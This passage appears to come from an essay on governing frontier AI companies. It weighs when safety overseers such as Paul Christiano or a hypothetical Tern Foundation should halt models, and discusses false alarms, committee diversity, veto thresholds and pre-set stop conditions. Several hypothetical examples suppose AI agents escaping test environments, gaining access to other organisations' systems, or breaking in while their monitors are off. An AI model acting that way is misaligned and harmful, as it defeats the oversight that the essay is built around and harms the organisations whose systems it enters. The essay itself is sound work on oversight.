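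One good answer to the fear of rivals is that most real decisions are about delays, not about stopping for good. If Tern is six months ahead, it can spend three months on tests and still be ahead. The director should then weigh the benefit of the tests against a small increase in *q*, which is a much easier decision. The argument from rivals is strongest when the companies are almost level, or when the overseer wants a very long pause.

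The companies' fears of each other can also be a reason to make a deal. Suppose Tern's rival has a worried overseer too, who uses the same numbers but thinks Tern is the careless one. Both companies continue, and both overseers accept a 10% risk, although each would prefer the 5% risk if everybody stopped. Each would agree to stop if she were sure the other would. Tern can therefore offer to stop if its rival does, and it loses nothing if the rival refuses. The difficult part is checking that both have stopped.

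Christiano thinks the risk will not fall to an acceptable level without coordination within and between countries. But he also says a developer can improve matters a lot by itself. It can strengthen its safeguards, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and work towards shared standards. In the Tern example, better safeguards would reduce the 10% risk without helping the rival much in the race. If Tern publishes what it learns and the rival copies the safeguards, the rival's 15% risk might fall too.

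### False alarms and lost legitimacy

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam on a large scale. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay did little harm, and the company learned something about releasing models in stages. But the premature alarm also gave people who dismiss warnings about AI an example that they still use.

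An overseer can lose legitimacy by appearing to act on fear, even when she isn't. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and gave almost no details, many people assumed that the directors had panicked about the technology. Outside lawyers later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. A board known for worrying about AI needs to explain its decisions especially well, because people will otherwise readily attribute them to fear.

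Trustees who stop a model because of their own fears are imposing an unusual belief on employees, investors and customers who never chose them. The company's legal documents give them some authority to do this, and investors could read about it before buying shares. But legal authority may not persuade the staff, whose support the trustees need for the decision to last.

It is very hard to find out whether a worried overseer is too worried, because only the catastrophe she fears would settle the question quickly. Suppose one director puts the risk of catastrophe over the next year at 4%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a catastrophe, as even the worried director expects, the observer should still give her a 49% chance of being right. If the directors' estimates were instead 15% and 0.3% over three years, and those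 years passed without a catastrophe, the observer should still give her about a 46% chance.

Most halts will probably turn out to be unnecessary, even if the overseer uses good tests. Suppose 40 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tests flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. An overseer who halts every flagged model will stop 36 dangerous models and 96 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of her halts will look like mistakes. The halts may still be worth it. At $200 million each, the 132 delays would cost $26.4 billion. If each of the 36 dangerous models would have caused a $100 billion accident, halting them would have prevented $3.6 trillion of harm.

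The staff might stop supporting an overseer after her third false alarm. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could then vote to overrule the trust. An overseer who loses her credibility over a minor danger may not be able to stop a serious one later.

People usually defend acting early by arguing that a company can end an unnecessary delay, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. This is a good reason to accept many false alarms, especially short ones. It is less convincing for a pause of several years, which can also do permanent harm. Patients may die waiting for medicines that AI would have helped to find, and a careful company that falls far behind may never catch up.

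### What a respected critic gives the company

Christiano's reputation is valuable to OpenAI because he is one of the best-known researchers in his field, and people who distrust Altman may trust him. Even if he changes little inside the company, his presence could help it recruit safety researchers and reassure officials. Open Philanthropy faced the same criticism when it took a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

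Some of the strongest objections appeared on the LessWrong forum, in the comments under Christiano's announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One commenter had given up his membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, because Christiano's views strongly influence it. He argued that the leading AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field over the past decade. He thought people in the field needed to speak honestly about those companies, and that Christiano had in effect promised not to by joining OpenAI's board.

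Another commenter thought it was fine for a few thoughtful people to give up their public voice so that they can "talk sense" inside powerful organisations, and that others should stay independent. Somebody replied that it was crazy to have to choose. That seems a fair complaint, but a director has to keep some secrets, or managers will stop telling her things. The arrangement works only if enough respected people stay outside, and there are not many of them. One reader wanted to know what somebody with Christiano's views would make of a new idea, and had trouble thinking of a substitute for him.

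Christiano's willingness to speak out matters because a director who loses a vote may have no other way to influence the company. Readers asked whether, when he left OpenAI in 2021, he had signed its standard agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company. He confirmed that he had signed it and had never addressed it publicly. He also said he had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and has none now. One of the people who raised the matter found his explanation reasonable. Another commenter considered technical work at OpenAI unethical but the board role defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the role proved indefensible.

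A worried overseer may also share too many of the staff's assumptions. Christiano and many OpenAI researchers believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that technical work inside the leading companies can do a lot to make it safe. If either belief is wrong, he may not notice, because the people he meets at OpenAI are likely to share it. His concern about loss of control could also distract him from smaller dangers. The SSC is responsible for safety in general, which includes chatbots that encourage a teenager to harm himself. These harms are much smaller than the death of most of humanity, but they are already happening, and a committee can act on them now.

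In Christiano's defence, he did not give OpenAI much of an endorsement. He said on his first day as a director that the company wasn't on track to make its product acceptably safe, and a company that wants good publicity does not usually choose a director who says that. Critics and journalists can now quote him whenever OpenAI claims that its safeguards are adequate. The alternative may also have been worse, because if he had refused, the Foundation could have met its deadline with somebody who knew far less about AI. The two directors OpenAI added in July both run banks.

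Christiano also asked the public to judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a better test than Open Philanthropy had for its seat on OpenAI's board, since even defenders of Holden Karnofsky's time there admitted that his influence would be hard to prove. The public can't currently apply the test to Christiano because the SSC's proceedings are confidential. If OpenAI delays a model, outsiders won't know whether he had anything to do with it.

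### Guarding against an overseer's bad judgement

An overseer can make better decisions about when to stop if she sets the conditions in advance. For example, the Tern Foundation might adopt a rule in January that Tern must stop all tests of a model within an hour if an agent running on it gains access to another organisation's systems. Tests could restart only after the Foundation's safety committee had seen an explanation and consented. If an agent broke out in June, nobody would have to debate whether the risk of catastrophe was 1% or 15% before stopping the tests. The rule would restrain both a complacent director who wanted to let the tests continue and a frightened one who wanted to shut down the whole company.

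A good condition specifies the event, the action, who decides whether the event has happened, and what the company must do before it can restart. Without a restart requirement, an anxious overseer could keep a temporary stop in place for years. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safer project that is ahead specifies an event and an action, but not who decides whether the event has happened. Written conditions may also miss a danger that nobody imagined, and a company can be tempted to relax them just before they take effect. The Tern Foundation could require a month's public notice of any change to the conditions and keep a general power to stop work in emergencies they don't cover.

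Membership matters as well. If all the members of a safety committee come from the same circle, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average opinion of *n* equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

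independent judges. For five members with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to only about 1.2 judges. With a correlation of 0.2, it comes to about 2.8. A committee would therefore gain more from a well-informed sceptic with no money in AI than from a second Christiano.

The present SSC has some of this variety, since it includes a former intelligence chief and a lawyer as well as two AI researchers. If it still has five members and decides by majority, Christiano needs to persuade two other members to win a vote. That keeps one alarmed director from imposing a decision on OpenAI, but it may not protect the public if the committee is complacent, because three of the five also sit on the company's board.

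The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose each of five committee members has an independent 16% chance of wrongly thinking that a harmless model is dangerous. If any one member could halt a model, the committee would halt 58% of harmless models. Requiring two members to agree would reduce this to 18%, and requiring three would reduce it to about 3%. A committee could use different thresholds for different decisions. For example, two members might be able to order a two-week pause, which would do little harm if they were wrong, while a longer stop would need three. The pause would give the worried members time to examine the evidence and try to convince a third.

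The overseer should publish her reasons, and they should make sense to people less worried than she is. Almost any employee can understand "Agents broke into another company while their monitors were switched off", but "I think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe" will convince only those who already trust her. Some details will have to stay secret for a time because they would help an attacker, but nobody can learn from reasons that are never published. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one person asked what had gone wrong with the movement's involvement in OpenAI, and whether it was too late to apply the lessons to Anthropic. Another answered that it was not clear anything had gone wrong.

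Directors could also record their forecasts before they hear each other's. The forecasts should include fairly common events, such as an agent escaping a test environment in the next six months or outside testers finding a serious fault that the company missed. A director who gives such events a 50% chance when they happen 10% of the time is probably too alarmed, and her colleagues can take that into account. They would learn much more about her judgement from 20 or 30 forecasts than from several years without a catastrophe. A good record on small events would be some evidence, though not proof, that she is right about superintelligence, and at present there is almost no evidence either way.

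Overseers also need evidence from people who neither work for the company nor share its outlook. Outside evaluators can provide some of this for the company's own models. When a decision depends on competitors, the overseer needs an independent estimate of how far ahead the company is and how careful its competitors are. Otherwise both judgments come from managers who want to continue. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for such an estimate every six months. If it put OpenAI five months ahead, managers could hardly claim that a six-week delay would let a more reckless company take the lead.
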